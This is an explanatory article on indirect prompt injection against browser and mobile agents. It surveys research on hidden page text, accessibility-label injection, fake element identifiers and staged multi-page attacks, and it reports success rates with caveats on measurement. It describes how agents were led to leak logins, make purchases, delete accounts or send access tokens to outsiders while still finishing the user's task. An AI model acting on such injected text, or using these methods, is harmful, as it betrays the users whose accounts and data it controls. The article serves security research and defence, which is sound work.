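# Prompt injection against browser agents through page metadata and multi-step web content

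## How a browser agent reads a web page, and how outside text can steer it

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts in a browser to carry out a user's task, such as booking a train or returning shoes. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, picks each step, and ordinary software does the clicking and typing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer browser agents, and Browser Use, Skyvern and AutoGen are open-source alternatives.

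Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the model reads while it works, which for a browser agent means web content. The text may be visible, as in a product review, or it may be in parts of a page that ordinary visitors never see, such as labels written for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It can also be spread across several pages that each contain a small request and together lead the agent to do something its user never requested.

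### The loop

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, describe a browser agent as a model inside a perception-action loop: it observes the current state, reasons about the next step, acts, and takes the result into account in the next decision. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, spell out what this means in BrowserGym, an open-source framework that many researchers use:

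1. BrowserGym opens a web address and extracts a text version of the page.
2. It assembles a prompt from a description of the setting, the user's goal, the page text and a list of available actions (click, scroll, fill a field and so on).
3. The model replies. BrowserGym searches the reply for an action and converts it into a function call.
4. The call runs in the live browser, the page changes, and the changed page is the starting point for the next round.

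This basic loop checks only the syntax of the model's reply. If the reply contains a well-formed action, the browser performs it, regardless of what prompted the model to produce it.

The model keeps no memory of its own between rounds. The agent software appends each observation to a working context, which serves as the agent's main memory (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, *GapLeak*, 2026). A sentence from the first page can therefore still be in the prompt when the agent reaches a payment form five pages later. Products differ in what they keep. Possible inputs include screenshots, text versions of the page, browser state and action histories (*Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, 2026).

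### What reaches the model

When a browser requests a web page, the server sends back headers, which are lines of technical information for the browser, followed by the page's HTML code. The browser turns the code into a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model), applies styling and displays the result on the screen. An agent can read the page at any of these stages, and the form in which the page reaches the model is called the page representation.

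Much of what the server sends never appears on the screen. This text is generally called page metadata, and it includes meta tags that describe the page to search engines, structured data that lists facts such as prices in machine-readable form, programmers' comments, and response headers. Accessibility attributes, such as an image's alt text, are labels in the code that describe elements to screen readers. A page's styling can also hide ordinary text by shrinking it, matching its colour to the background or moving it off the screen.

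Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) use four representations of a web page in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Plain text is the page with its markup stripped out. HTML keeps the tags, attributes, scripts and comments, and the raw response adds the headers. A snapshot of the rendered page preserves cues about which elements are visible and usable. The choice of representation matters for safety because the models they tested followed injected text most often when it came as plain text.

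Many agents use the accessibility tree, the browser's structured list of a page's elements, roles and labels, which exists for screen readers and other assistive software. According to *Region4Web* (2026), BrowserGym requests the tree from the Chrome browser, discards entries with no accessible content and writes each remaining one as a line with an identifier, a role, a name and a value. The tree's appeal is that it is shorter than HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field for a parcel's weight that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. However, in *Read More, Think More* (2026), the more capable models completed more tasks with HTML than with the tree, while weaker models often did worse with HTML. Developers of strong agents therefore have a reason to give them HTML, including its hidden parts.

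Other agents work from screenshots. Kang and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google in this group, and note that such an agent may have to scroll to find a button further down the page, as a person would. An agent that reads the DOM may have the button in its input from the start, along with text that a human visitor cannot see.

The table shows what each representation usually passes on. Individual products differ from it because developers filter and add to these inputs in their own ways.

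| Part of the page | Plain text | HTML | Raw response | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible words | yes | yes | yes | yes, unless a label replaces them | yes, once on screen |
| Accessibility attributes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Text hidden by styling | often | yes | yes | depends on the method | no |
| Meta tags | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Structured data | rarely | yes | yes | no | no |
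| Comments in the code | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Response headers | no | no | yes | no | no |

*TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki home page in three of these forms. The HTML opens with a meta tag that is absent from both the accessibility tree and the screenshot. For text hidden by styling, the result depends on how the text is hidden and how the page is read. A browser leaves an element out of the accessibility tree if the styling turns off its display, but keeps text that the styling only moves off the screen or paints in the background colour. A plain-text extractor that works from the code ignores styling and includes all of this text.

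Some agents receive a page in several forms at once. The test environment in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), for example, supplies raw HTML, a screenshot and the accessibility tree. In a small comparison in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), adding a screenshot to the tree made no significant difference to attack success or task completion, although one might expect it to help a model notice that some of its text is invisible.

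### One button, several readings

Suppose a shop's web page for a kettle has a button with the visible text "Add to basket". The developer copied the button from another part of the site and forgot to change its accessibility label, which still reads "Save for later".

| Reader | What arrives |
|---|---|
| A sighted shopper | A button that reads "Add to basket" |
| Screenshot | A picture of the same button |
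| Plain-text extractor | The words "Add to basket", with no sign that they belong to a button |
| Accessibility tree | A button named "Save for later" |
| HTML | Both phrases, one as the button's text and one as its label |

The accessibility tree omits the visible words because a label in the aria-label attribute takes precedence over them. This rule comes from W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, which describes how browsers work out a single name for each element and expose it to assistive software. MDN's *aria-label*, a reference page for web developers, gives the attribute's usual use, which is to name a button that shows only an icon and would otherwise have no name. The attribute causes problems when an element already has a visible name. WebAIM's *Decoding Label and Name for Accessibility* describes a link that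 reads "Apply now" on the screen but carries the label "PDF", so a screen reader announces only "PDF".

An agent that works from the accessibility tree will probably press this button when the user asks it to save the kettle for later, and so put the kettle in the basket. An agent that works from screenshots will not make that mistake. Accessibility specialists knew about this problem before browser agents existed. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* warns that a mismatched name "may function as a hidden command" that voice-control users can set off by accident.

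Some evidence suggests that such differences change what agents do. Kang and colleagues tested six agents on a page with a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both read the page's structure, so they may have found the button in the code, but Skyvern also extracts some structure and did not click it.

*Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) is a more direct test, using advertisements. The researchers cloned an Austrian news site and gave three models, all running in Browser Use, tasks such as taking out a subscription. The models never clicked the banners at the side of the page, even when the image included an "Order Now" button. The researchers then added text, invisible to people, that described the banners as clickable. When this was ordinary text placed off the screen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked a banner in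 9 of 10 runs, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each clicked in all 10. When the text was in accessibility attributes, Claude clicked in none of the runs, GPT-4o in 4 and Gemini in all 10. When it was in a made-up attribute addressed to language models, no model clicked.

Invisible text can change where an agent clicks, but the effect depends heavily on the model and on which field contains the text. The test dates from 2025, its models are now several generations old, and each condition had only ten runs per model. The banners also led to the subscription page the agents were already trying to reach, so the hidden text changed their route but did not make them act against the user.

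### Who can write to a page

A page on a large site usually has several authors. Khodayari and colleagues sort injected text by whether it comes from the site's operator, from contributors whose content the site hosts (a job advertisement, a marketplace listing), or from people who comment or post. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) adds advertisers, whose content reaches a page through an advertising network, and people who write emails and shared documents. Johnson and colleagues consider a browser extension that quietly alters pages after they arrive.

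These people differ in how much of the page they control. The operator controls everything, including the response headers. A commenter normally controls only the words of a comment, and the site's software decides how to display them. An experiment that places text in an accessibility attribute therefore applies only to attackers who own the site, have broken into it or have found a feature that lets outsiders fill in that attribute (some sites let users write alt text for the images they upload), while one that places text in a review applies to anyone with an account. If two studies report similar success rates, the attack that needs less access is the more widespread danger because more people can carry it out.

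### Why page text can work as an instruction

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A shop's database stores a customer's name in a field meant for names, and a well-written program never runs the contents of that field as a command. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the page and the history of earlier steps as one input, with no such separation between them. It then produces the continuation its training makes likely, and that training has also made it good at following instructions wherever they appear in the input.

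Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model which retrieves outside documents "blurs the line between data and instructions", so a stranger can remotely affect another person's session by placing text where the model is likely to find it. They compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. They also observed that the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open, was affected by instructions on that page even when the user couldn't see them. Three years later, Khodayari and colleagues still describe many applications as joining developer instructions and third-party content without any reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

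Web pages contain many legitimate directions, such as "enter the date as day, month, year", and a browser agent that ignored them could not fill in a form. A blanket rule against obeying web pages therefore would not solve prompt injection. The agent has to judge which directions serve the user's task, and an attacker can write directions that appear to serve it.

When a chatbot misreads a page, the result is a bad answer, and the user may notice. When an agent misreads one, the loop turns the model's reply into a click or a submitted form before anybody has looked at it. How much damage that can do depends on what the agent can reach. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents by where they run:

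- Extension-based agents work inside the user's own browser, with its open tabs and logged-in accounts.
- Local clean-browser agents start a fresh browser without saved logins, but on the user's machine, where they can still reach files.
- Remote isolated agents run on a distant computer with access to neither, although some, Operator among them, could keep credentials that the user had entered in an earlier session.

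A website will usually treat a request from a logged-in browser as the user's own. Cheong and colleagues describe a user who wants to return a purchase and tells the agent only the item, the date and the reason. The agent can still reach the full order history and payment details through the user's logged-in account. Some products put a check between the agent misreading a page and acting on it. Nitu and colleagues found that Operator paused for confirmation at logins, purchases and subscriptions, whereas Browser Use could go through such steps without stopping.

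Outside text can steer a browser agent in two ways. The first is hidden text on a single page, where one observation contains the whole instruction and the attack succeeds if the model acts on it. The second is influence that builds up over several pages or steps. A staged injection splits an instruction across pages so that each page contains only a small step, and the earlier steps stay in the agent's history and affect later ones. Influence can also build up without an injection. Cheong and colleagues study forms that draw out more information than the user's task requires, even though all the text is visible and relevant to the task. A filter that searches for hidden instructions would not detect these forms.

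### Counting successes and failures

In experiments on these attacks, the user task is what the user asked for, and the attacker goal is what the injected content is meant to make the agent do. Attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent achieves the attacker goal. Intermediate success means the agent takes at least one step towards that goal, whether or not it finishes. Task completion is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user task, and researchers can measure it with or without an attack or a defence.

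In these ten invented runs, the user wants the kettle, but text on the page is meant to make the agent sign the user up for a newsletter. Signing up takes two steps: opening the sign-up page, then submitting the form.

| Run | Opened sign-up page | Submitted sign-up form | Ordered kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
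| 5 | no | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | yes | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | yes |

The attack success rate is 20% (runs 2 and 8), the intermediate success rate is 50%, and task completion is 70%. In run 2 the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, and a user who checked only that the kettle had been ordered would suspect nothing. Cheong and colleagues therefore also count the runs in which the agent finishes the task and discloses nothing unauthorised. Here, the agent ordered the kettle without the newsletter in 60% of runs. In run 5 it completed neither task, which improves the attack figures without making the agent safer. A low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, because a defence that stopped the agent from doing anything would also reduce attack success to zero.

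An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on how success is defined as on the attack itself. Johnson and colleagues tested whether injected text could make an agent give away login details on eleven websites that they had not used to prepare the attack. The attack leaked both the username and the password on three sites (27%), and at least one of the two on six (55%).

Small samples also add uncertainty. With two successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 6% to 51%.

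## Laboratory tests with instructions on a single page

In the simplest laboratory test of prompt injection, researchers put one instruction on one page, give a browser agent an ordinary task that leads it to that page, and record what the agent does. Some have hidden the instruction from human visitors, and others have left it visible in a comment or post.

### Early tests with invisible text

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) added invisible form fields to copies of real websites and checked whether an agent would type personal data into them. Some of the fields had persuasive text in the aria-label attribute. The agent, SeeAct, first used a screenshot to describe the next action in words, then used the HTML to find the matching element. The researchers tested 177 steps from realistic tasks. In the most successful version of the attack, the agent entered a specific item of personal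 data, such as a name, in up to 70% of them.

The invisible fields never captured the user's full request, because SeeAct used a screenshot to determine what to type, and the fields did not appear in it. When the researchers made the fields faintly visible, the agent leaked the full request in 16% of steps.

*AdvAgent* (2024) used a trained model to write page text that users cannot see. The method needed only the target agent's responses, not access to its internals. However, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *MUZZLE* that AdvAgent ran on frozen snapshots of pages, so it could not show what an agent would do after its first wrong step.

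Both attacks require control over the page's code. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object that an attacker with that much control has easier options, such as using a shop's checkout form to collect every customer's card number without deceiving an agent. The objection is weaker when the attacker wants the user's full request, which a website would not normally receive. Liao and colleagues also found the full request the hardest to obtain.

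### The accessibility tree

Several early tests used text aimed at the accessibility tree. Examples include the labels in EIA and a pop-up in *DoomArena* (2025) whose hidden text imitated the tree's format. In July 2025, Johnson and colleagues were the first to make the tree the main subject of a test. They ran a BrowserGym agent on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and added text to pages from five real websites. They found this text with an automated search that used the model's internals.

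Each site had its own target action. On a tour company's site, the agent was meant to click a banner advertisement, and on the site of Norway's UN mission, it was meant to open the mission's Twitter page. On a chess site, it was meant to refuse to play on the grounds that this would be cheating. A site's owner might also use text like the chess example to turn agents away.

The researchers tested each site with 200 different user goals. The agent's reply triggered the target action at least 83% of the time on every site, and the rate was lowest on the tour company's site. A test counted as a success if BrowserGym accepted the agent's single reply and converted it into the target action. The researchers did not follow each task to its end, so it is unknown how often an agent would have noticed the mistake and recovered.

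Their login test was closer to a real theft. The text sat in a window that stood in for a malicious browser extension and was meant to make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider. The agent leaked both the username and the password on seven of the eight pages the researchers had used to prepare the attack, but on only three of the eleven new ones. With so few pages, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of full leaks on new pages runs from about 10% to 57%.

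The attack text did not work on two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, although Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar text affected several models at once. The attack often failed when the user's goal had one obvious action, such as clicking the logo to return to the home page. It sometimes failed because the model began its reply by reasoning about the goal, as BrowserGym's prompt suggests.

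These figures are now dated, and they come from a small model in a basic loop without defences, attacked with text tailored to that model. Johnson and colleagues did not try the same text on an agent that reads HTML or screenshots, so they showed that the accessibility tree can carry an attack, but not that it is more dangerous than other page representations.

### Hidden labels on Android

Android builds an accessibility tree for apps much as a browser does for web pages, and many phone agents rely on it. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026) tested two such agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two open-weight models. The researchers carried out 420 runs, placing instructions in nine places, including notifications, notes, a web page and hidden labels. In nearly all the runs, the attacker's goal was a harmless stand-in for a real attack: the agent was to open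 the phone's settings, look up the build number and include it in its answer.

The hidden-label condition tests the accessibility channel on its own. The researchers wrote an app that showed ordinary text on the screen and put an extra instruction only in the accessibility tree. The user asked the agent to read and summarise the visible content.

| Agent | Model | Runs | Took a step towards the attacker goal | Achieved it |
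|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 95% | 95% |
| MobileRun | Qwen 3.6 35B | 20 | 65% | 65% |
| Mobile-Use | Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Mobile-Use | Qwen 3.6 35B | 5 | 80% | 40% |

In Mobile-Use, Qwen started pursuing the attacker's goal in four of five runs and completed it in two. A study that recorded only completed attacks would have missed half of the four failures. Because there were only five runs, the 40% completion rate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 12% to 77%.

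MobileRun also supplied a screenshot in half of its runs, which made little difference to how often the hidden labels worked. Gemma achieved the attacker goal in ten of ten runs with the screenshot and nine of ten without it, and Qwen in six of ten with it and seven of ten without. Across all the hiding places, the effect of screenshots was inconsistent. They reduced Gemma's average attack success rate from 89% to 62% in one of MobileRun's modes and raised it from 85% to 90% in another.

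Hidden labels worked about as well as text the user could have read. In MobileRun, an instruction in a shopping list succeeded in 90% of runs with either Gemma or Qwen. An instruction in a web page's terms and conditions succeeded in 95% of runs with Gemma and 60% with Qwen. The comparison is rough because the user's task changed along with the instruction's location.

Evtimov and colleagues' objection does not apply to the hidden-label condition, even though the attacker controls the whole app, because an agent can leave the app and act elsewhere on the phone, where the app's developer normally has no access. Similarly, a malicious website could use a visitor's agent to act in other accounts where the visitor is logged in. It is less certain whether the rates carry over to browser agents, since Deivasigamani and colleagues tested neither browser agents nor commercial models.

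### Text that passes for page structure

Agents can also go wrong when the page contains no injected instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies outside content that imitates trusted metadata (the labels and identifiers that the agent's own software adds to what it reads).

Many browser agents give the model a summary of the page in which every element has a number. When the model asks for a click on number 7, the software looks up 7 in a private list and clicks the matching element. The summary also contains untrusted text, such as product reviews. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to summarize a product's reviews. One review included text that resembled an entry for a harmless button but gave the number of the shop's "Buy Now" button. The model asked to click the harmless button to read more reviews,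 and the agent bought the product.

Choi and colleagues distinguish agent data injection from instruction injection, the ordinary form of prompt injection, by dividing the model's input into instructions, trusted data and untrusted data. The attacker can write only in the untrusted data. In an instruction injection, the model responds roughly as it would if the attacker's text were among the instructions. In an agent data injection, it responds as if the text were among the trusted data, and the agent continues with the user's task using false information about the page.

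The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, on Google's coding tool Antigravity, which can also browse, and on the open-source Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking but did not identify the element, so the user could not spot the problem. The attack failed on OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot easily predict.

To compare six models, the researchers asked them questions about artificial page summaries and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained the injected data. The attack succeeded in every case with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, in 93% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash, in 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 33% with both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With random identifiers, the rate fell to zero for all six models unless the attacker had the correct identifier. When the attacker had it, the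 rate was between 60% and 100%.

A further experiment suggests how much models had improved since Johnson and colleagues' test. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking and other services but no browser. With no defences beyond its own training, GPT-5.2 fell for 0.2% of 935 instruction injections and 49.1% of 108 data injections. The 0.2% probably understates the risk, because the instruction injections were the benchmark's existing ones and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.2, but the gap is still large. Training a model to ignore outside commands does little to protect it when the outside text contains no command. A filter for injected instructions had the same weakness, catching 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections.

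### Comments and posts that anyone can read

In WASP, a benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, the attacker has only an ordinary user account. The benchmark uses working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects, and the attacker can only create issues, posts and comments. It has 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the account's email address, and pairs each with two harmless user tasks.

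Depending on the model, agents began to follow the injected instruction in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' limited ability to complete the attacker's task. If they are right, the low completion rates provide little reassurance, because they would rise as agents improved.

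Better attacks can also narrow the gap. MUZZLE, by Syros and colleagues, is a program that monitors an agent, chooses a place it visits where an outsider could post, and revises the injected text after failures. The researchers ran it on four web applications (a code-hosting site, a forum, a classifieds site and a database tool) with two agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, and three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B. They tested each combination of agent, model and attacker goal five times. Where possible, the program checked the application itself for the attack's effect, and a person verified every success.

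Across their 100 runs, the agent adopted the attacker's goal 71 times and completed it 44 times. Lack of ability does not explain all of the gap between these figures. On the forum, GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's goal in ten of fifteen runs and completed it in all ten. GPT-4o adopted it in twelve but completed it in seven, often returning to the user's task when it reached an irreversible step such as deleting an account. An agent's design also matters. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a component that operates the browser, and the planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded. It therefore could not detect when the other component had started pursuing the attacker's goal.

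Syros and colleagues also compared their injected texts directly with WASP's fixed template. Over 30 runs, their texts succeeded in 86.7% and the template in 20%. But they had chosen attacker goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the 86.7% measures how reliably a proven attack works again, not the chance of finding one.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* introduces TRAP, a benchmark of 18 tasks on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each task has 35 injected texts, for 630 combinations. An attack counts as successful if the agent clicks a button or link in the injected text and lands on the attacker's site, on the reasoning that the attacker controls everything the agent reads from then on. The benchmark does not record what the agent does next, such as whether it gives away a password.

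Six models clicked in 25% of 3,780 runs, with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate, 17%, but it completed only 22% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Llama's low click rate may reflect its general difficulty with websites more than resistance to the attack.

Small changes to the injected content had large effects, as did its placement. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail copy, three models clicked a button in 46% to 66% of cases and a link in 6% to 9%. Many sites let users post links but not buttons, so fewer attackers could probably achieve the higher rates. On the LinkedIn copy, where the user wanted to know in which countries a candidate could work, injected text succeeded in more than half of cases when it was in the candidate's "About" section and in 4% or fewer when it was in a random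 post in the feed. Mentioning the user's task in the injected text raised the average success rate on a calendar task from 3% to 19%.

TRAP's attacks also carried over between models far better than Johnson and colleagues' did. On average, 82.5% of the texts that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models. For texts that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the average was 39%. TRAP's texts consist largely of ordinary persuasive language, which any capable model can read, whereas Johnson and colleagues used a search that fitted the text to a single model. Persuasion is therefore more practical for an attacker who does not know which agent will visit a page.

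Shapira and colleagues report the highest success rates for visible text, which they placed in comments and images on their own travel website. They demonstrated attacks on four agents and describe nine kinds of unwanted action, including joining a video call with the camera on, sending a local file to a stranger and posting on social media. In a follow-up with Browser Use, they tested each combination of action and model 20 times, with success rates from 80% to 100%. For the more complex actions, they sometimes had to reword the text before it worked, so these rates partly reflect wording chosen because it succeeded.

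OpenAI's Operator was harder to steer because it often asked the user for confirmation. It posted an embarrassing comment in the user's name only after the user asked it to handle the whole task while they were away. Its safeguards depended partly on how much freedom the user gave it.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Success rate |
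|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | The page's code | Agent types one item of personal data into an invisible field | up to 70% |
| Johnson and colleagues, five sites | Part of the page's code | One reply triggers the target action | at least 83% |
| Deivasigamani and colleagues, hidden labels | An app | Agent looks up and reports the build number | 40–95% |
| Choi and colleagues, page summaries | Text on the page | Model's answer contains the injected data | 33–100% |
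| Evtimov and colleagues | Posts and comments | Agent completes the attacker goal | 0–17% |
| Syros and colleagues | Posts and comments | Agent completes the attacker goal after an automated search | 44% |
| TRAP | Text that users can edit | Agent clicks a button or link | 13–43% |
| Shapira and colleagues, follow-up | Comments | Agent carries out the unwanted action, sometimes after rewording | 80–100% |

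The rates in the last column can't be used to rank attacks or agents, because the studies define success differently. In WASP, the same runs of o1 give a rate of 86% if a first step counts as success and 17% if it doesn't. Most of those runs would probably count as successes under a criterion like TRAP's.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 20% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 49% of cases with three tries, and in 89% with ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a program such as MUZZLE adjusts its attacks after failures, but more tries still raise the chance of success. *Conartist* (2026), which presents a newer system for testing agents, adapted MUZZLE to a different benchmark and capped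 it at three attempts per case. MUZZLE's results there would not be comparable with its original ones even if the agents were identical.

Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy because the researchers can hold the agent, the task and the criterion constant. Examples include the gap between buttons and links in TRAP and the small effect of screenshots on hidden labels in MobileRun. A single-page test can also show that an attack is possible, because one verified purchase or deleted account is enough to show that an agent's safeguards can fail.

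A single-page laboratory test cannot measure how often prompt injection happens to users, because the researchers choose a task that leads the agent to the injected text. That frequency depends on how much of the public web contains such text and how often agents visit those pages. A single-page test also leaves out staged injection.

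## Laboratory tests with instructions spread over several pages

In *WebTrap* (May 2026, revised December 2026), Liu, Pan and colleagues tested a staged injection on browser agents, with a small part of the instruction on each of several pages. They argue that single-page attacks have two weaknesses on long tasks. Agents seldom finish attacker goals that take many steps. Agents that take up the attacker's goal also tend to abandon the user's task, and a user who gets no answer may ask why.

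### Hijacking an agent partway through a task

In one test, the user wanted the title of the travel website page where hotel guests can request separate cooking utensils. Liu and colleagues had added text to three pages along the way to try to make the agent create an access token for a software project and send it to an outside address. The text on the home page only directed the agent along a particular route. The text on a later page presented creating and sending the token as something the agent had to do before the user's task, and directed the agent to one more page. That last page contained the instruction to create and send the token, then return and finish the user's task.

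Liu and colleagues call this mid-task hijacking, because the agent completes the attacker's goal during a longer task and then finishes the user's task. People who delegate a search usually check the answer, but that wouldn't expose the attack because the answer is correct. The agent's log would still show the extra actions. On the longest tasks, hijacked runs averaged 16.6 steps and unaffected runs 9.9, so a user who watched the browser, or software that checked each action, might notice.

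The researchers use dual-goal success, the share of runs in which the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task, to measure how often an attack leaves no trace in the result. This share cannot be calculated from the separate success rates for the two goals. If the attack succeeds in half of all runs and the agent finishes the user's task in half, dual-goal success could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how many runs achieve both.

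### Results on an artificial website

Liu and colleagues built their own website so that they could vary the length of a task without changing anything else about it. A language model wrote the pages, and a program linked each one to at most two further pages and back to the previous one. The answer to the user's question was 6, 8 or 10 clicks from the start, and the agent could move only by clicking buttons on the page. The 21 attacker goals came from the WASP benchmark, 12 for GitLab and 9 for Reddit. The researchers paired each goal with two user tasks, which gave 24 pairs for GitLab and 18 for Reddit at each length. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open-weight model from 2025.

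In a pilot study, agents encountered a single request along their route to take a detour and then resume the user's task. In 20 runs per setting, they followed one-step detours more often than longer ones. This suggests that an attacker could get agents to follow a long detour more often by requesting it in short pieces, although 20 runs can reliably reveal only large differences.

In the main experiment, an attack succeeded if the agent completed every operation in the attacker goal in order. On long GitLab tasks, WebTrap succeeded in 66.67% of runs. The best of six single-page attacks, a text template from WASP with the user's task filled in, succeeded in 58.33%. Each pair ran once, so these rates correspond to 16 and 14 of 24 runs. The 95% confidence intervals, about 47% to 82% and 39% to 76%, overlap heavily, so the two-run gap is no evidence that spreading instructions over several pages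 works better.

The dual-goal results have a firmer basis. The researchers ran all 42 long pairs three times, for 126 runs per attack.

| Outcome on long tasks | WebTrap | WASP template |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals completed | 60 (47.62%) | 22 (17.46%) |
| Attacker goal only | 12 (9.52%) | 11 (8.73%) |
| User task only | 42 (33.33%) | 43 (34.13%) |
| Neither | 12 (9.52%) | 50 (39.68%) |

The 38-run gap in the top row is very unlikely to be chance, even though the 126 runs repeat only 42 pairs. The agent finished only the user's task in almost the same number of runs under both attacks. The main difference is that the agent often finished neither task under the template, whereas it more often finished both under WebTrap.

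The table also shows that WebTrap achieved the attacker's goal more often than the other attack, in 72 runs (57%) compared with 33 (26%). Both attacks succeeded less often here than in the single-run results for the same 42 pairs, where the rates were 71% and 40%.

On medium-length tasks, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal in 30 of 126 runs under WebTrap and in 10 under the best single-page attack. Under two other attacks, which put the instruction in a link, the agent completed only the user's task in 87% of medium-length runs. These two attacks never achieved the attacker's goal, so the high completion rate is not evidence that they can hide a successful attack.

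WebTrap was easier to notice when the agent searched folders of files instead of web pages. The attacker's goal was to find a private file and email it to an outsider. WebTrap succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, and four single-page attacks succeeded in none. The agent finished the user's task in only 40% of runs under WebTrap, compared with 95% without an attack.

### What each page contributes

Unlike the six single-page attacks on the website, WebTrap included a request to return to the user's task, so some of its advantage in dual-goal success may come from that request rather than from staging. Tests with parts of the attack removed help separate the two effects. Each row covers 24 runs on long GitLab tasks.

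| Version of WebTrap | Attacker goal completed | User task completed |
|---|---|---|
| All three pages | 16 | 18 |
| Without the page that starts the detour | 8 | 3 |
| Without the page that makes the goal a precondition | 9 | 4 |
| Without the page that requests the goal | 3 | 0 |
| Only the page that requests the goal | 6 | 12 |

The bottom row shows a single-page attack that keeps the design of WebTrap's last page, including the request to return. The agent completed the attacker's goal in 6 runs, so it completed both goals in at most 6. With all three pages, it completed the attacker's goal in 16 of the 24 runs and the user's goal in 18, so it must have completed both in at least 10. Spreading the attack over several pages therefore seems to make it more effective than the last page's design alone. The minimum difference of four runs in completing both goals is too small to be conclusive,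 but the difference in attacker goals, 16 against 6, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Removing a page also sharply reduced how often the agent finished the user's task. Without the text that starts the detour, the agent took a step towards the attacker's goal in only 8 runs and finished the user's task in only 3. If a moderator deleted one of the three texts, the attack would probably become weaker and easier to notice.

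Other changes had smaller effects. The attack succeeded in 12 runs instead of 16 when the texts no longer referred to the surrounding page content, although agents still took a first step almost as often. It succeeded in 14 runs when the researchers moved two of the texts off the shortest route.

### Why longer tasks may be more vulnerable

Liu and colleagues also examined how the length of an agent's history affects its next decision. They gave the model invented records of folder searches 4 to 10 levels deep. Some records followed the correct path, and others had entered a wrong branch. The researchers measured how often the model continued along the path and whether it could tell if the path was correct.

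The model was more likely to continue when the record was longer, whether the path was right or wrong. It was also more likely to judge a longer record to be wrong, doing so for 53% of records at 4 levels and 83% at 10. It therefore got worse at recognising correct paths and better at recognising wrong ones. Its average accuracy over both kinds varied between 43% and 73% with no trend, so longer records made it more likely to doubt a path without changing how well it could tell right from wrong.

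The researchers think WebTrap benefits from both tendencies. The agent follows the detour out of a habit of continuing, and by the last page it is more willing to believe that its original path was mistaken. The evidence for the habit of continuing is fairly direct, but the role of doubt is more speculative, since a suspicious agent might just as well reject the detour.

In complete runs on the website, WebTrap achieved the attacker's goal in 23 of 42 short tasks and 30 of 42 long ones. The difference could be due to chance. Most of the single-page attacks also did best on long tasks, so longer tasks may help prompt injection whether or not the attacker spreads the instructions over several pages.

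### How far the results carry over

Attacks are easier to complete on the artificial website because the agent only has to click through prepared pages, without filling in a real GitLab form. Agents completed the same 21 goals in at most 17% of cases on WASP's working copies of GitLab and Reddit, while a WASP template succeeded in 58% of long GitLab runs on Liu and colleagues' website. The models also differed, but the comparison is a reason not to treat WebTrap's 67% as a rate for real sites.

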